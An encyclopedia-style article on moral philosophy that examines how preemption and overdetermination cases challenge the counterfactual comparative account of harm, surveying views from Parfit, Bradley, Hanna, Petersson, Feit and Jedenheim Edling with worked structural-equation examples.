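# Harm when a backup cause would have done the same damage: preemption and overdetermination as objections to the counterfactual comparative account

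## What the counterfactual account says about harm, and the cases that trouble it

The counterfactual comparative account of harm (CCA) is a theory in moral philosophy about what it takes for an event to harm a person. In *Plural harm*, Carlson, Johansson and Risberg (2023) state the usual version, on which an event harms a person if and only if that person would have been better off without it. If a driver knocks down a cyclist who would otherwise have ridden home unhurt, the collision harms the cyclist, and the size of the harm is the difference between how well off the cyclist is and how well off the cyclist would have been.

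The counterfactual comparative account runs into difficulty when something else would have done the same damage anyway. Suppose two people independently shoot a third at the same moment, and each shot is enough to kill. If either person had not fired, the victim would still have died from the other's shot. The account therefore implies that neither shot harmed the victim, though the natural judgement is that each did. This is a case of overdetermination. In cases of preemption, one cause does the damage, and a backup that would otherwise have done it is cut off or comes too late.

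CCA is an account of overall harm, meaning an event's net effect on a person. An operation that saves a patient's life but leaves a wound is bad for the patient in one respect, which philosophers call a pro tanto harm. But the patient is better off with the operation than without it, so on CCA it does no overall harm. A parallel account covers benefit, and *Counterfactuals, Indeterminacy, and Value* (Peet and Pitcovski 2022) treats the two as a single theory on which events are harmful or beneficial to varying degrees.

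Johansson and Risberg (2025), in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm*, call CCA currently the most popular account of harm. Much of its appeal comes from its ability to explain harms that consist in missing out on something. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, describes a thief who steals medicine on its way to a patient. The thief never touches the patient, who dies of the illness, but CCA counts the theft as a harm because the patient would have lived had the medicine arrived. CCA can also explain why dying painlessly in their sleep is bad for someone, since it deprives them of the life they would have had. Pitcovski (2022), in *Explaining Harm*, ultimately rejects CCA but grants that it handles these cases well, and that accounts that define harm as causing something bad do not.

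CCA also separates harm from blame. A boulder that falls on a hiker harms the hiker whether or not someone pushed it, a point Hanna takes from the philosopher Ben Bradley. Bradley is the account's best-known critic. De Villiers-Botha (2017) reports in *Harm* that Bradley considers CCA the most plausible account available but fatally flawed, partly because of preemption.

LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026) summarises a paper by Adam Wingårdh, another critic of the account, who thinks the special cases have limited force. Wingårdh objects that in most ordinary cases of harm, it is neither true that the victim would otherwise have been better off nor true that the victim would not have been.

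### Reading "would have been better off"

The definition depends on a claim about what would have happened, so it needs a rule for when such claims are true. The standard rule, due to Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, ranks possible worlds (complete ways things could have gone) by how closely they resemble the actual one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), "If P were the case, Q would be the case" is true when some world with both P and Q is closer to ours than any world with P and without Q. (A separate clause covers an impossible P.) Hanna builds this rule into the account, so that an event is overall harmful for S if and only if S is better off in the closest possible world where the event doesn't occur than S is as a result of the event.

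The verdict then depends on which world is closest. On Lewis's standard reading, one holds the past fixed until just before the event, makes the smallest change that removes it, and lets the laws of nature run on from there. Suppose both shooters fired on a commander's signal. If the first had not fired, the signal would still have been given and the second would still have fired. Lewis's reading therefore rules out reasoning backwards, which would conclude that the first would not have fired only because no signal came, so the second would not have fired either and the victim would be alive. Lewis allowed that some contexts license backward reasoning, and Hanna thinks a few harm cases may be among them. But such reasoning does not support the intuitive verdict about the two shooters if their decisions were independent, because a world where neither fires needs two departures from actuality,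 while a world where only one refrains needs one.

### Two Shooters, worked through

Structural equations make the calculation explicit. As Beckers, Chockler and Halpern explain in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), a structural causal model describes a situation with variables. Factors outside the model determine the values of some variables, and each of the others has an equation that gives its value in terms of the rest. To find out what would have happened if a variable had been different, one replaces its equation with a constant, leaves the other equations unchanged, and solves again.

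Carlson and colleagues call the case Two Shooters. Let A be 1 if the first shooter fires and 0 otherwise, let B be the same for the second, and let D be 1 if the victim dies. Either shot kills, so

D = A or B.

Let W be the welfare in the rest of the victim's life, which is 100 if the victim lives and 0 if the victim dies, so that W = 100 × (1 − D). The harm of an event is what W would have been without the event minus the actual W.

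1. Both fire. A = 1 and B = 1, so D = 1 and W = 0.
2. Remove the first shot. Set A = 0 and leave B = 1. Then D = (0 or 1) = 1, and W = 0. The harm of the first shot is 0 − 0 = 0.
3. Remove the second shot instead. Now A = 1 and B = 0, so again D = 1 and W = 0. The harm of the second shot is also 0.
4. Remove both. Now D = 0 and W = 100.

Together the two shots leave the victim worse off by 100, but on the counterfactual account neither shot does any harm. If the second shooter had stayed away, the first shot would have had a harm of 100. The second shooter's presence therefore reduces that harm to zero, without changing the first bullet or the wound it makes.

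Steps 2 and 3 apply what lawyers call the but-for test, which is a check on whether the outcome would have happened without the event. In *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, Dyrkolbotn (2017) formally defines a variable X as a but-for cause of an outcome when the outcome holds in the model and X has some other possible value that would make the outcome fail. CCA applies the same kind of test to the victim's welfare. The two tests can give different results, since an event may be necessary for one particular death but make no difference to how well the victim's life goes, because the victim would have died seconds later anyway.

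Dyrkolbotn's own example shows, as the shooters example does not, that the but-for test can give different results for the same actions, depending on which alternatives the model allows. Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison, Julie gives him a whole one, and Bob dies. Jane's half is not a but-for cause, because Julie's dose suffices without it. Whether Julie's dose is a but-for cause depends on what else she could have done. If she could have given nothing, it is, because Bob would then have received only half a dose and lived. If the model allows her only the alternative of giving half, neither dose is a but-for cause, because the two halves would still add up to a lethal dose.

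### Four kinds of case

Two Shooters is a case of simultaneous overdetermination, in which both causes run their full course and neither interrupts the other. Sarmiento, Bourgne and Ganascia (2025), in *Formalising Overdetermination in a Labelled Transition System*, model this pattern as an electric chair circuit with a voltage source and two switches in parallel. Current flows if the source is on and at least one switch is closed. Two people close the switches at the same instant. If only one of them had done so, the current would still have flowed.

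In other cases the backup never acts. A thief steals a bicycle from a yard. A second thief had settled on the same bicycle for the same night, hears that it is gone, and stays home. Write T for the first theft, S for the second and L for the owner's loss:

S = not T, and L = T or S.

In fact T = 1, so S = 0 and L = 1. If we set T to 0, the equation for S gives S = 1, and L is still 1. The owner would have lost the bicycle either way, so on CCA the theft did the owner no harm. This is in one respect odder than Two Shooters, where one might hope to attribute the damage to the two deadly acts together, because here only one theft took place and the second thief stayed at home. (If we remove the first theft but keep the second thief at home, the owner keeps the bicycle, and some formal definitions of causation use this comparison.) Philosophers of causation call this early preemption, because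 the main process stops the backup before the damage is done.

In late preemption, by contrast, the backup is already under way but arrives too late. In Bradley's example Heart Attack, which Hanna quotes, Batman dies of a heart attack just before a flaming cannonball would have killed him. Nothing diverts the cannonball, but Batman is already dead when it arrives. The heart attack does deprive him of the moment before impact. If the years he might otherwise have had are worth 100, that moment might be worth 0.01, and a small difference in pain between the two deaths could easily outweigh it. Hanna concludes that, on CCA, the heart attack is overall harmful if it hurt more than the cannonball would have, and otherwise it is harmless or even a benefit. The fact that Batman died of it hardly affects the verdict. Nobody in the story does anything wrong, so anger at a culprit cannot explain the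 intuition that the heart attack harmed him.

The remaining kind is preemption of one's own worse act. In the standard example, known as Dark Knight, an attacker chokes someone they would otherwise have dismembered. CCA implies that the choking does not harm the victim and even leaves them better off than they would have been.

Writers draw these distinctions differently. Sarmiento and colleagues note that for some authors late preemption requires the damage itself to cut off the backup, while for others nothing interrupts the backup and it merely fails to finish. They also list trumping. In the usual example, a major and a sergeant shout "Advance!" together, and the soldiers, who obey the senior officer, advance because of the major. Trumping resembles overdetermination because both orders reach the soldiers, but only the major's order causes the advance. This difference doesn't matter for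 CCA. Without the major's order, the soldiers would have advanced on the sergeant's, so anyone whom the advance injures would have been injured just the same.

All of the examples also stipulate that the backup would certainly have worked, but a real second thief might change his mind. Hanna mentions the view that claims about what a free agent would have done have no truth value, and suggests that one could then speak of what the agent would probably have done. CCA would then have to call some acts probably harmful. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because CCA would still imply that the more reliable the backup, the less harm the first thief probably does.

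### Alarms, brakes and controllers

Engineers build backups into safety systems, so the same structures occur there. Beckers and colleagues took up the subject because autonomous systems, unlike people, have no informal understanding of harm. In one of their examples, a military drone must decide whether to bomb a camp. The camp turns out to hold refugees, whom a nearby rebel group was about to attack and kill. The drone bombs the camp and kills the refugees, who would have died anyway. Beckers and colleagues share the intuition that the drone harmed the refugees. They class the case as late preemption, though a stricter user of the terms might call it early because the rebels had not yet attacked.

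Three simpler systems show how the but-for test behaves. "Agents" here can be people or programs.

| System | When the failure occurs | What happened | Take away one act | But-for test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An alarm that needs both its sensor and its relay | Either part is off (F = A or B) | Two agents each disable one part | The alarm still fails | Neither disabling passes |
| A car with two brakes, either of which can stop it | Both brakes are out (F = A and B) | Two agents each cut one brake | The car stops | Each cut passes |
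| A controller whose backup has the same fault | Either controller sends the bad command, and the backup acts only if the first sends nothing (F = A or B, B = not A) | The first controller sends the bad command | The backup sends it instead | The first command does not pass |

The alarm case has the same structure as Two Shooters. Because the alarm has no redundancy, one broken part would have silenced it, and the agents broke two, so the damage is overdetermined. The brakes are redundant, and the test gives the opposite result. If the driver loses 100 in a crash, restoring either brake would have prevented the whole loss, so each cut counts as a harm of 100 and the two harms sum to 200 for a single crash. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, accepts the counterpart of this for benefits. When four rescuers are all needed to save a hundred miners, each counts as saving a hundred. The harms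 CCA assigns to individual acts therefore need not sum to the victim's loss. They can add up to more, as with the brakes, or to nothing, as with the alarm.

The controller case resembles that of the thief with a rival at home. If a reviewer deletes the bad command and reruns the log, the result depends on what replaces the command. If the first controller sends nothing, the backup takes over and causes the same damage, masking the first fault. If the first controller sends the correct command, the backup never activates and there is no damage. Both alternatives remove the bad command, and the equations don't determine which is closer to what actually happened, which is the same difficulty that arose with Julie's alternatives.

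### Where the objection came from

These cases had already defeated the but-for test as a theory of causation. David Hume wrote in 1748 that, where one object causes another, the second would never have existed without the first. Lewis developed this idea into a theory in 1973, and saw at once that causation could not be defined as simple dependence. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version of the standard example, two assassins, A and B, take aim at a dictator. A fires and kills the dictator, and B, who sees A pull the trigger, does not fire. A's taking aim caused the death, but the death does not depend on it, because B would have fired if A had not.

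Lewis answered by defining causation in terms of chains of dependence. A's bullet in mid-flight depends on A's having taken aim, and the death depends on the bullet in mid-flight because B has already given up by then. No such chain leads from B to the death. This definition handles early preemption but not late preemption. In an example by Ned Hall, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. Billy's rock is also on its way throughout the flight of Suzy's, so the shattering doesn't depend on any intermediate stage of that flight.

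Lewis tried further repairs in 1986 and 2000. Simultaneous overdetermination worried him less because he thought people have no clear judgement about which shot is the cause. Hitchcock (2007) observes that many others count such cases as counterexamples. Andreas and Günther, in *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts*, regard the simple theory as refuted. Northcott (2021), in *Pre-emption cases may support, not undermine, the counterfactual theory of causation*, acknowledges that almost everyone shares this view but disagrees with it.

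A better theory of causation does not automatically fix CCA, because CCA does not refer to causes. Lewis's chains give the right answer about who killed the dictator, but they do not change the comparison of the dictator's welfare, since B shoots in the closest world where A does not take aim.

Parfit brought the cases over to harm in 1984. Parfit's principle, labelled (C6), says that "an act harms someone if its consequence is that someone is harmed more." In Parfit's Case One, X and Y shoot and kill a man, and either shot would have been enough. In Case Two, X tricks the man into drinking a poison that will kill painfully within minutes, and Y kills him painlessly before it takes effect. Parfit accepted that by (C6) neither X nor Y harms the man in either case, and held that they act wrongly because they harm him together. (In a 1988 draft, Parfit (1988), in *What We Together Do*, withdrew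 the claim that morality must appeal to what people do together.)

To make the verdict on Y easier to accept, Parfit introduced Case Three, in which Y kills the poisoned man as a side effect of saving someone else's life. Parfit argued that Y surely ought to do this, since the man loses nothing by it, and that Y's act affects the man in the same way in Case Two. This is a good argument about what Y should do, but less clearly one about what "harm" means, and Parfit acknowledged that (C6) revises the ordinary use of the word.

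Critics of CCA did not accept the revision. Hanser pressed the preemption objection in *The metaphysics of harm* (2008), and Hanna lists Seana Shiffrin, Frances Kamm, Molly Gardner and Michael Rabenberg among those who agree that CCA gets such cases wrong. Their examples involve competing free acts by different agents. Bradley's Heart Attack (2012) removes the agents, and Bradley concluded that moral theory would do better to replace the notion of harm altogether. Most later writers have tried to save the notion, either by defending CCA's verdicts or by changing the account. In *The preemption problem*, Johansson and Risberg (2019) argue that none of the repairs proposed by then succeeds. In *The New Challenge of Preemption and Overdetermination*, Thieme (2026) thinks that even the critics have missed the real significance of the cases, which lies in what grounds a harm, meaning the facts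 that make it the case that someone is harmed.

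## The view that no single act did overall harm

Some philosophers accept CCA's verdict on these cases and try to explain why it looks wrong. Klocksiem takes this approach to preemption in *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (2012). In Heart Attack, Batman dies of a heart attack just before a flaming cannonball would have killed him. Klocksiem holds that the heart attack is a pro tanto harm but not an overall harm. On this view, people who feel that it harmed Batman are right, because a pro tanto harm is a real harm, and they are wrong only if they infer that it left him worse off overall. Hanna endorses this answer with one qualification.

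The distinction between overall harm and harm in one respect has some use. Even in life-saving surgery, the cut gives doctors a reason to look for an equally effective treatment that avoids it. De Villiers-Botha suspects that the distinction confuses harm with permissible harm. Perhaps the surgeon simply harms the patient, and consent or the greater harm averted justifies it. That explanation is incomplete, since events that nobody has to justify can also have mixed effects. Cowpox, for example, makes a milkmaid ill for some days but protects her from smallpox.

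### What Batman has reason to care about

The best argument for CCA's verdict comes from a concession by Bradley, who rejects the account. Suppose Batman knows that he is about to die whatever happens. According to Hanna, Bradley says that Batman probably wouldn't care, and shouldn't care, whether his heart or the cannonball kills him, and grants that this supports the claim that the heart attack does no overall harm. Bradley thinks that harm matters prudentially, meaning that people have reason, for their own sake, to care whether something harms them. If Batman has no such reason to mind the heart attack, it is hard to see how it harms him overall.

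A drug that prevented the heart attack but did not stop the cannonball would give Batman only one more moment of life, so he would have no reason to pay much for it. If there were no cannonball, the same drug would be worth nearly everything he owns. According to CCA, the heart attack likewise does almost no harm in the first case, and in the second it does harm equal to the value of all his remaining years. Anyone who says that the heart attack does equal overall harm in both cases has to explain why preventing it should be worth so much more to him in the second.

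Hanna's one qualification is that Batman should still care which death would hurt more.

But the argument has a gap, because being indifferent between two things doesn't show that either is harmless. A prisoner who must undergo one of two equally painful punishments has no reason to prefer either and good reason to dread both. The test shows only that, given the cannonball, Batman is no worse off with the heart attack than without it. Defenders of CCA say that "no overall harm" means just this. Critics can accept the comparison and deny that it measures harm, and Carlson (2018) argues that CCA itself conflicts with harm's prudential relevance.

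### A painless killing

Klocksiem's reply needs an account of what makes an event pro tanto harmful. Hanna starts from a list in Bradley's earlier work, on which an event is pro tanto harmful for a person if and only if

1. it is intrinsically bad for the person (bad in itself, as pain is), or
2. it brings about something intrinsically bad for the person, or
3. it prevents something intrinsically good for the person.

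The heart attack is on the list because it is painful. But it also seems pro tanto harmful because it kills Batman, and that is hard to explain with the list. Death is bad largely because it prevents goods, and an event prevents a good only if the good would otherwise have come about. The clause about prevention therefore relies on the same comparison as CCA and fails in the same cases.

Hanna illustrates this with a version of the two shootings in which the victim dies instantly and painlessly, and either shot alone would have had the same effect. Neither shot causes any pain, and neither prevents any good, because the other shot would have killed the victim anyway. By the list, then, neither shot is even a pro tanto harm. This is a serious problem for the reply, because it explained the sense that each shot harms the victim as a response to pro tanto harm, and here there is none.

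One possible reply is that a bullet wound is bad in itself, even if it is painless. Hanna doesn't assume this, and thinks the explanation would be incomplete anyway, since the shots seem harmful because they kill, not only because they wound. The reply would also make the verdict depend on which theory of well-being is true, and Bradley counts CCA's neutrality on that question among its strengths. De Villiers-Botha argues that CCA only appears neutral, and the painless shooting gives her argument some support.

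### Hanna's fourth condition

Hanna prefers to add a fourth condition, under which an event is also pro tanto harmful if it belongs to a group of events that together satisfy at least one of the original three. The two shots together deprive the victim of a future, so each is pro tanto harmful as a member of the pair. The heart attack forms such a group with the events involving the cannonball.

This gives the wanted answer, but the condition needs a theory of which events together harm someone. Hanna borrows one from the philosopher Neil Feit without defending it, and Carlson and colleagues argue that Feit's theory is fatally flawed. If they are right, Hanna's condition needs a different theory.

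The fourth condition also covers more events than Hanna needs. If the heart attack is pro tanto harmful because it belongs to the group, so is the flight of the cannonball, which reached Batman only after he was dead. The original intuition was that the heart attack harmed him and the cannonball came too late to do so. Under this condition, both events are pro tanto harmful, and the only difference is the pain of the heart attack.

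Another difficulty is how much membership in a harmful group counts toward an event's overall harm. Hanna calculates overall harm by adding up the event's intrinsic badness, the badness of what it brings about and the goodness of what it prevents, and weighing the total against the corresponding benefits. Membership isn't part of this sum. If it counted as any amount of harm, each painless shot would be overall harmful, contrary to the verdict Hanna defends. So membership must count for zero. But Hanna adopts Bradley's definition of a pro tanto harm as a feature that contributes to overall harm, and a feature that always counts for zero doesn't contribute to it.

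The comparison with surgery fails at the same point. The surgeon's cut does real harm, but saving the patient's life outweighs it. The painless shooting has no benefit to outweigh a harm, yet the shot's overall harm is still zero. Hanna could answer that a shot's membership in the pair contributes to the harm of the pair and not to the harm of the single shot. But then the pair does the harm, and calling each shot pro tanto harmful adds little.

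### Petersson on making a difference

Petersson (2018), in *Over-Determined Harms and Harmless Pluralities*, defends CCA without softening its implications in this way. He holds that the two shots do not harm the victim, either individually or together. In his own example, a journal rejects a manuscript if either of its two reviewers recommends rejection, and both do. The author would have been better off if the journal had accepted the paper, but the journal would still have rejected it if only one reviewer had changed their mind.

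Many philosophers would say that the two reviewers together harm the author, because the author would have been better off if neither had recommended rejection. Petersson objects that we should instead ask what would have happened if the pair of recommendations had not occurred, which requires only that one of them be missing. By stipulation, each reviewer would have recommended rejection even if the other had not. So, on Lewis's rule, if they had not both recommended rejection, one of them still would have. The journal would still have rejected the paper, so the pair did not make the author worse off.

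In Two Shooters, the argument is about which row of the calculation to use. Removing both shots leaves the victim with a welfare of 100. Removing the pair, in Petersson's sense, means moving to the closest world in which "A = 1 and B = 1" is false. One shot is still fired in that world, so the victim's welfare is 0.

Petersson argues that anyone who still calls the pair harmful has given up the idea that harming someone requires making a difference for the worse. That idea was the reason for accepting CCA, and without it overdetermination is not a problem.

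Lewis's later theory of causation, on which a cause need only affect how or when an event happens, also does not show that an individual reviewer harmed the author. Each reviewer may count as a cause of the rejection under this theory, since one favourable review would have changed the wording of the letter, but the author would have been no better off with the reworded letter.

Petersson offers several explanations of why the idea of joint harm is so attractive even to people who think harm requires a difference for the worse. One draws on Michael McDermott's observation about pairs of unrelated events. "If the first had not occurred, the second still would have" sounds true, while "if they had not both occurred, one still would have" sounds false, because the latter brings to mind a world with neither event. Talk of what would have happened without "the plurality" likewise brings to mind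 a world with neither act, though the description of the case rules that world out.

The word "together" may also mislead. It suggests accomplices, neither of whom would have acted alone, and in such a murder the pair of acts does make a difference. Feit compares the case to four people carrying a boat, where each person's effort normally matters, but the two shooters act independently and either shot is enough. Petersson also suspects a confusion over the phrase "smallest group", which theories of joint harm use to exclude irrelevant events. The smallest group of actual events whose complete absence would have saved the victim contains both shots. This is easily misread as saying that both shots were needed for the death.

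These explanations account well for the thought that the shooters harm the victim together. They account less well for the thought that each shooter harms the victim, which Carlson and colleagues consider the more intuitive judgement. Someone who makes that judgement by looking only at the first bullet and the wound it makes isn't confusing what one shooter does with what the shooters do together.

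The view also has to account for the victim. Jedenheim Edling (2021), in *A new principle of plural harm*, takes it as evident that people suffer harm in these cases, and follows others in looking for a plurality of events that does the harming. Petersson (2004), in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, had argued that "who or what harms me?" may have no definite answer if harming means making a difference for the worse. This is less paradoxical than it sounds, because the death itself passes CCA's test, since the victim would have been better off if they had not died. So CCA can say that the death harms the victim, and deny only that any of the acts leading to it does.

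### Another killer's readiness

The view is least attractive when a killer uses it as a defence. An assassin can avoid the charge of harming the target by making sure that a second assassin stands ready. In Two Shooters, each gunman can cite the other in his defence. Hanna accepts this consequence and holds that CCA is right about rival killers for the same reason that it is right about the heart attack.

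Even defenders of CCA hesitate when the attacker is the one who would otherwise have done something worse. In Dark Knight, CCA counts the choking as a benefit to the victim. Bradley objects that people could then turn the pain they cause into a benefit merely by becoming so violent that they would otherwise have done worse. In *Some Acts Really Harm*, Eggleston (2025) defends the standard account against other criticisms but calls this verdict preposterous when the account is read in terms of the closest possible world. Eggleston adds that the more malevolent a person is, the more of their cruel acts will count as benefits, and the more benevolent a person is, the more of their kind acts will count as harms. Hanna accepts the verdict only for an attacker who has lost control, and changes the comparison for free acts.

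Defenders of this view answer the case of the rival killers by saying that an act can be wrong without harming anyone. Bradley himself notes that some explanations of wrongness don't mention harm, such as rules against killing or the standard of what a virtuous person would do. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their effects, can't use these explanations so easily. Petersson proposes in the 2004 paper that each shot is wrong because it starts a causal tendency towards the death, a process that will kill the victim unless the other shot does so or both do so jointly. By "tendency" he means something under way on a particular occasion, as when ice begins to give way under a skater, not a statistic about what shots usually do.

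Unlike Hanna's fourth condition, this proposal distinguishes the thief who takes the bicycle from the rival who stays at home, since the rival sets nothing in motion. It also allows for justified exceptions. If one shooter's bullet also saves a bystander and there is no better way to do it, firing is right, though the tendency to kill still counts against it. Petersson thinks firing would have been wrong if the shooter could have saved the bystander without firing at the victim. That is plausible, but it relies on the intuition in dispute. A strict consequentialist will ask why the tendency should matter when the victim loses nothing by it, and Petersson doesn't claim to prove that it does. He claims only that anyone who thinks it wrong to fire one of the two shots should locate the wrong in what the shot sets in motion, because merely being one of the pair doesn't explain why firing it is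 wrong.

Christopher Kutz, a philosopher who writes on complicity, discusses the principle that people are accountable for a harm only if they made a difference to whether it occurred. Combined with CCA, the principle would excuse both shooters. Kutz rejects it and bases accountability for jointly produced effects on people's intentions to take part in a common project. Petersson thinks this goes too far. It would also be little help with two gunmen who know nothing of each other. Petersson requires responsible people to be causally involved in the outcome, but not to have made a difference to it. On his view, both shooters are co-responsible for the death.

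This view doesn't excuse the killer, but it does require changes to principles that rely on harm. John Stuart Mill held that people may be restrained against their will only to prevent harm to others. If neither shot harms the victim, and the pair doesn't either, Mill's principle, read with CCA's definition, gives no ground for stopping either gunman alone. It would permit stopping both, since that would prevent the death. Hanna is willing to accept some revision, and thinks that popular principles about harm are often too simple and that the general importance of harm is still an open question.

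## The view that the acts harm the victim together

Parfit said that the two shooters harm the victim together because the victim would have lived if both had acted differently. Neil Feit developed this idea in *Plural Harm* (2015), which keeps CCA for single events and extends it to groups of events. Feit holds that some facts about harm are "irreducibly plural". Carlson and colleagues, who reject the view, illustrate it with pearls that together form a circle, although no single pearl forms one. Similarly, two shots could together harm someone although neither shot does.

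Feit calls such a group a plurality, which is only a way of speaking about several events at once, not a third, larger event with the two shots as its parts. A single event counts as a plurality of one, so CCA becomes a special case of the wider theory.

CCA on its own leaves the victim with a loss that no act accounts for. Jedenheim Edling objects that there can't be a harm without a harmer, just as there can't be an effect without a cause. Feit attributes the whole loss to the two shots together. But the comparison with causes can also count against Feit. In *Overdetermining Causes*, Schaffer argues that when two rocks hit a window at the same moment, each throw is a cause of the shattering, not only the two throws together. If so, it is natural to think that each shot harms the victim, which Feit denies. Feit can answer, as Petersson does about the two reviewers, that a cause need not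 make a difference to anyone's welfare.

### Which events belong to the group

Events don't count as harming a victim together just because the victim would have been better off if none of them had happened. The victim would have been better off if neither shooter had fired and a certain blackbird had not sung, but the blackbird did no harm. Parfit made the same point with Fred Astaire dancing nearby. He therefore required the group to be the smallest one such that, if everyone in it had acted differently, the victim would have escaped harm. Feit restated this requirement for events, since heart attacks and cannonballs can do harm too.

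The word "smallest" causes trouble when groups tie. Jedenheim Edling describes a platform that kills a hundred miners if two or more people stand on it, and three people do. Taking away any two of them would save the miners, so three pairs tie and no group is the smallest. Read literally, the definition implies that the three people do not harm the miners, even together.

The minimal plurality account, as Carlson and colleagues formulate it, avoids counting heads. A group of events E harms a person S if and only if

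1. S would have been better off had none of the events in E occurred, and
2. E contains no smaller group such that S would have been better off had none of the events in that group occurred.

The two shots meet both conditions. The two shots and the birdsong together fail the second, because the absence of the two shots alone would have been enough. (Some formal definitions of causation use a similar minimality condition.) On the platform, each of the three pairs meets both conditions.

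Feit thinks the minimal account still leaves something out. In Three Shooters, X, Y and U fire at Z at once. Any two of the bullets would kill Z, but one alone would not even injure Z. On the minimal account, each pair of shots harms Z, because Z would have been unhurt without the pair but would still have died if only one of its shots had been missing. The three shots together do not harm Z on this account, because the absence of just two would have been enough to leave Z unhurt. Feit wants to say that all three together do harm Z, so his General Plural Harm counts a group as harmful if it meets the two conditions above or consists of groups that do.

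A drawback of this addition is that any two harms to the same person combine into a further harm. In Jedenheim Edling's example, a finger caught in a door in childhood and a parking ticket in adulthood would count as harming their victim together. Feit answers that a full theory should specify when a person suffers a harm, which would keep the two harms separate. It is also doubtful that Three Shooters requires the addition. Every shooter already belongs to a harmful pair, and Carlson and colleagues don't find it obvious that all three together also do harm, since two shots would have been enough.

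Feit then introduced degrees of harm. On Quantified Plural Harm, a group of events harms S to degree n if S would have been better off by n had none of them occurred, and the same is not true of any smaller group within it. A group also harms S to degree n if it consists of groups that each meet this test for n.

Measuring harm by degree helps with a case that Jedenheim Edling calls Torturers. X and Y each press a button, and the victim suffers 100 units of pain. X's button alone would have caused 100 units, and Y's alone 75. The victim would have suffered 25 units less without X's press, no less without Y's, and 100 less without either. On General Plural Harm, X's press is harmful by itself, so the pair isn't minimal and Y's press isn't counted as part of the harm. On the quantified version, the pair harms the victim to degree 100, since removing either press alone would have spared the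 victim less than that.

But the quantified version has an odd implication in other cases. Suppose that someone would have been better off by 5 if only the first of two events had not occurred, better off by 10 if only the second had not occurred, and no better off if neither had occurred. On this version, the two events don't together harm that person, but they would if the person would have been better off by 5 without either event alone. Carlson and colleagues call this difference completely arbitrary.

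### When one act depends on the other

Alastair Norcross devised cases in which one attacker's opportunity depends on what the other has done. In the version that Jedenheim Edling calls Poisoner and Shooter, X tricks Norcross into drinking a poison that will soon kill him painfully. Because the poison tastes bitter, he goes to a soda machine, where Y has been waiting for someone to practise on and shoots him dead. If Norcross had not drunk the poison, he would not have gone to the machine, and Y would have given up.

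Norcross would have been better off with neither the poisoning nor the shooting. But he would also have been better off if he just hadn't been poisoned, because then nobody would have shot him. The pair therefore fails the minimality condition. The shooting isn't harmful by itself, since without it he would have died of the poison. So on General Plural Harm, the poisoning harms Norcross, and the shooting isn't one of the events that together harm him.

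Now suppose that Norcross was already thirsty and on his way to the machine. Without the poison, Y would still have shot him, so the pair is minimal and Y's shot belongs to a harmful group. Jedenheim Edling argues that whether the shot belongs to such a group shouldn't depend on whether Y needed X's help to find a victim.

His own definition, New Plural Harm, keeps the first condition and Feit's rule for combining groups but replaces the second condition. The new condition is that, for each event in the group, S would not have been better off if that event had occurred without the others. In Poisoner and Shooter, this means supposing that the shot occurs without the poison, even though there would in fact have been no shot without the poison. Norcross would then die of the shot. If he were poisoned but not shot, he would die of the poison. The pair meets the condition, so X and Y harm him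 together.

Feit worried about a milder case. A joke makes Norcross hoarse and sends him to the machine, where Y shoots him, and the Coke he has just bought turns out to contain a deadly poison. Feit conceded that the shooting belongs to no harmful group, and defended this verdict by replacing Y with a freak electrical discharge, which people are less inclined to call harmful. Jedenheim Edling shows that Feit conceded too much, because the purchase and the shot form a harmful pair on Feit's own definition. Without the purchase, Norcross would still have been shot. Without the shot, the Coke would have killed him. If neither had happened, he would have lived.

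New Plural Harm has a problem with rescue cases, however. X poisons someone, and once the pain has begun Y gives an antidote that saves the victim's life but would have killed anyone who had not taken the poison. The victim would have been better off with neither act, because there would have been no pain. Either the poison or the antidote alone would have killed the victim. New Plural Harm therefore implies that the poisoner and the rescuer together harm the victim. Feit's definition does not, because Y would not have given the antidote without the poisoning, so the absence of the poisoning alone would have been enough to spare the victim the pain.

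Jedenheim Edling doesn't find his result very counterintuitive. He points out that acts can each benefit a person and still harm that person together. Suppose two people each press a button and someone suffers great pain as a result. If only one of them had pressed, the pain would have been even worse, and if neither had, there would have been none. He also suspects that Y's good intentions mislead us, and asks us to imagine that Y gave the antidote in order to kill. The button example is convincing, but the rescue differs from it because both presses help to produce the pain, while the antidote ends pain that has already begun.

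### Painkillers, Deadly Mixture and Late Shooter

Carlson and colleagues test the definitions with three further cases. In Painkillers, Z has a terrible headache and takes two pills, A and B, which cure it but cause slight heartburn. Either pill alone would have cured the headache without causing heartburn, and if Z had not taken one, Z would still have taken the other. In Deadly Mixture, X and Y independently inject Z with two substances that are harmless alone but highly toxic in combination, and Z dies. In Late Shooter, X shoots Z dead and Y later fires into the corpse. If X had not fired, Y would still have fired and killed Z.

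The table gives Z's welfare in each case, with numbers chosen for illustration.

| Case | Both events occur | Without the first | Without the second | Without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Shooters | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Painkillers | 90 | 100 | 100 | 40 |
| Deadly Mixture | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Late Shooter | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Taking pill A made Z worse off by 10, since without it Z would have had 100 instead of 90, and the same is true of pill B. Each is a harm on CCA, and General Plural Harm combines harms, so taking the two pills harms Z. Feit treats benefit the same way as harm, with "worse off" in place of "better off". If Z had taken neither pill, Z would have been worse off by 50, and skipping just one would not have made Z worse off, so the pair meets both conditions for a benefit. The two pills together are therefore both overall harmful and overall beneficial to Z, which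 Carlson and colleagues take to be conceptually impossible. The quantified version has the same result because the two harms are equal. New Plural Harm also has this result.

One could also require that a harmful group of events leave the person worse off than if none of them had occurred. This removes the harm in Painkillers but causes trouble in another case. Z is dying of a snake bite, and three people each inject a dose of antidote. One dose cures, but two or more kill. Z would still die if one injection were taken away, would live if two were, and would die of the snake bite if all three were. Each pair of injections is harmful, as each pair of shots was in Three Shooters. But under the extra requirement the three injections together are not harmful, while the three shots together are. Feit can hardly accept this, since he gave up the minimal account in order to count the trio as harmful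 in such cases.

Another reply is that taking both pills harmed Z and taking at least one benefited Z. This is a sensible description of what happened, but "taking at least one pill" isn't a particular event. If such things can do harm, plural harm isn't needed to explain Two Shooters. "Being shot by at least one of them" would already meet CCA's test, because the victim would have lived without it.

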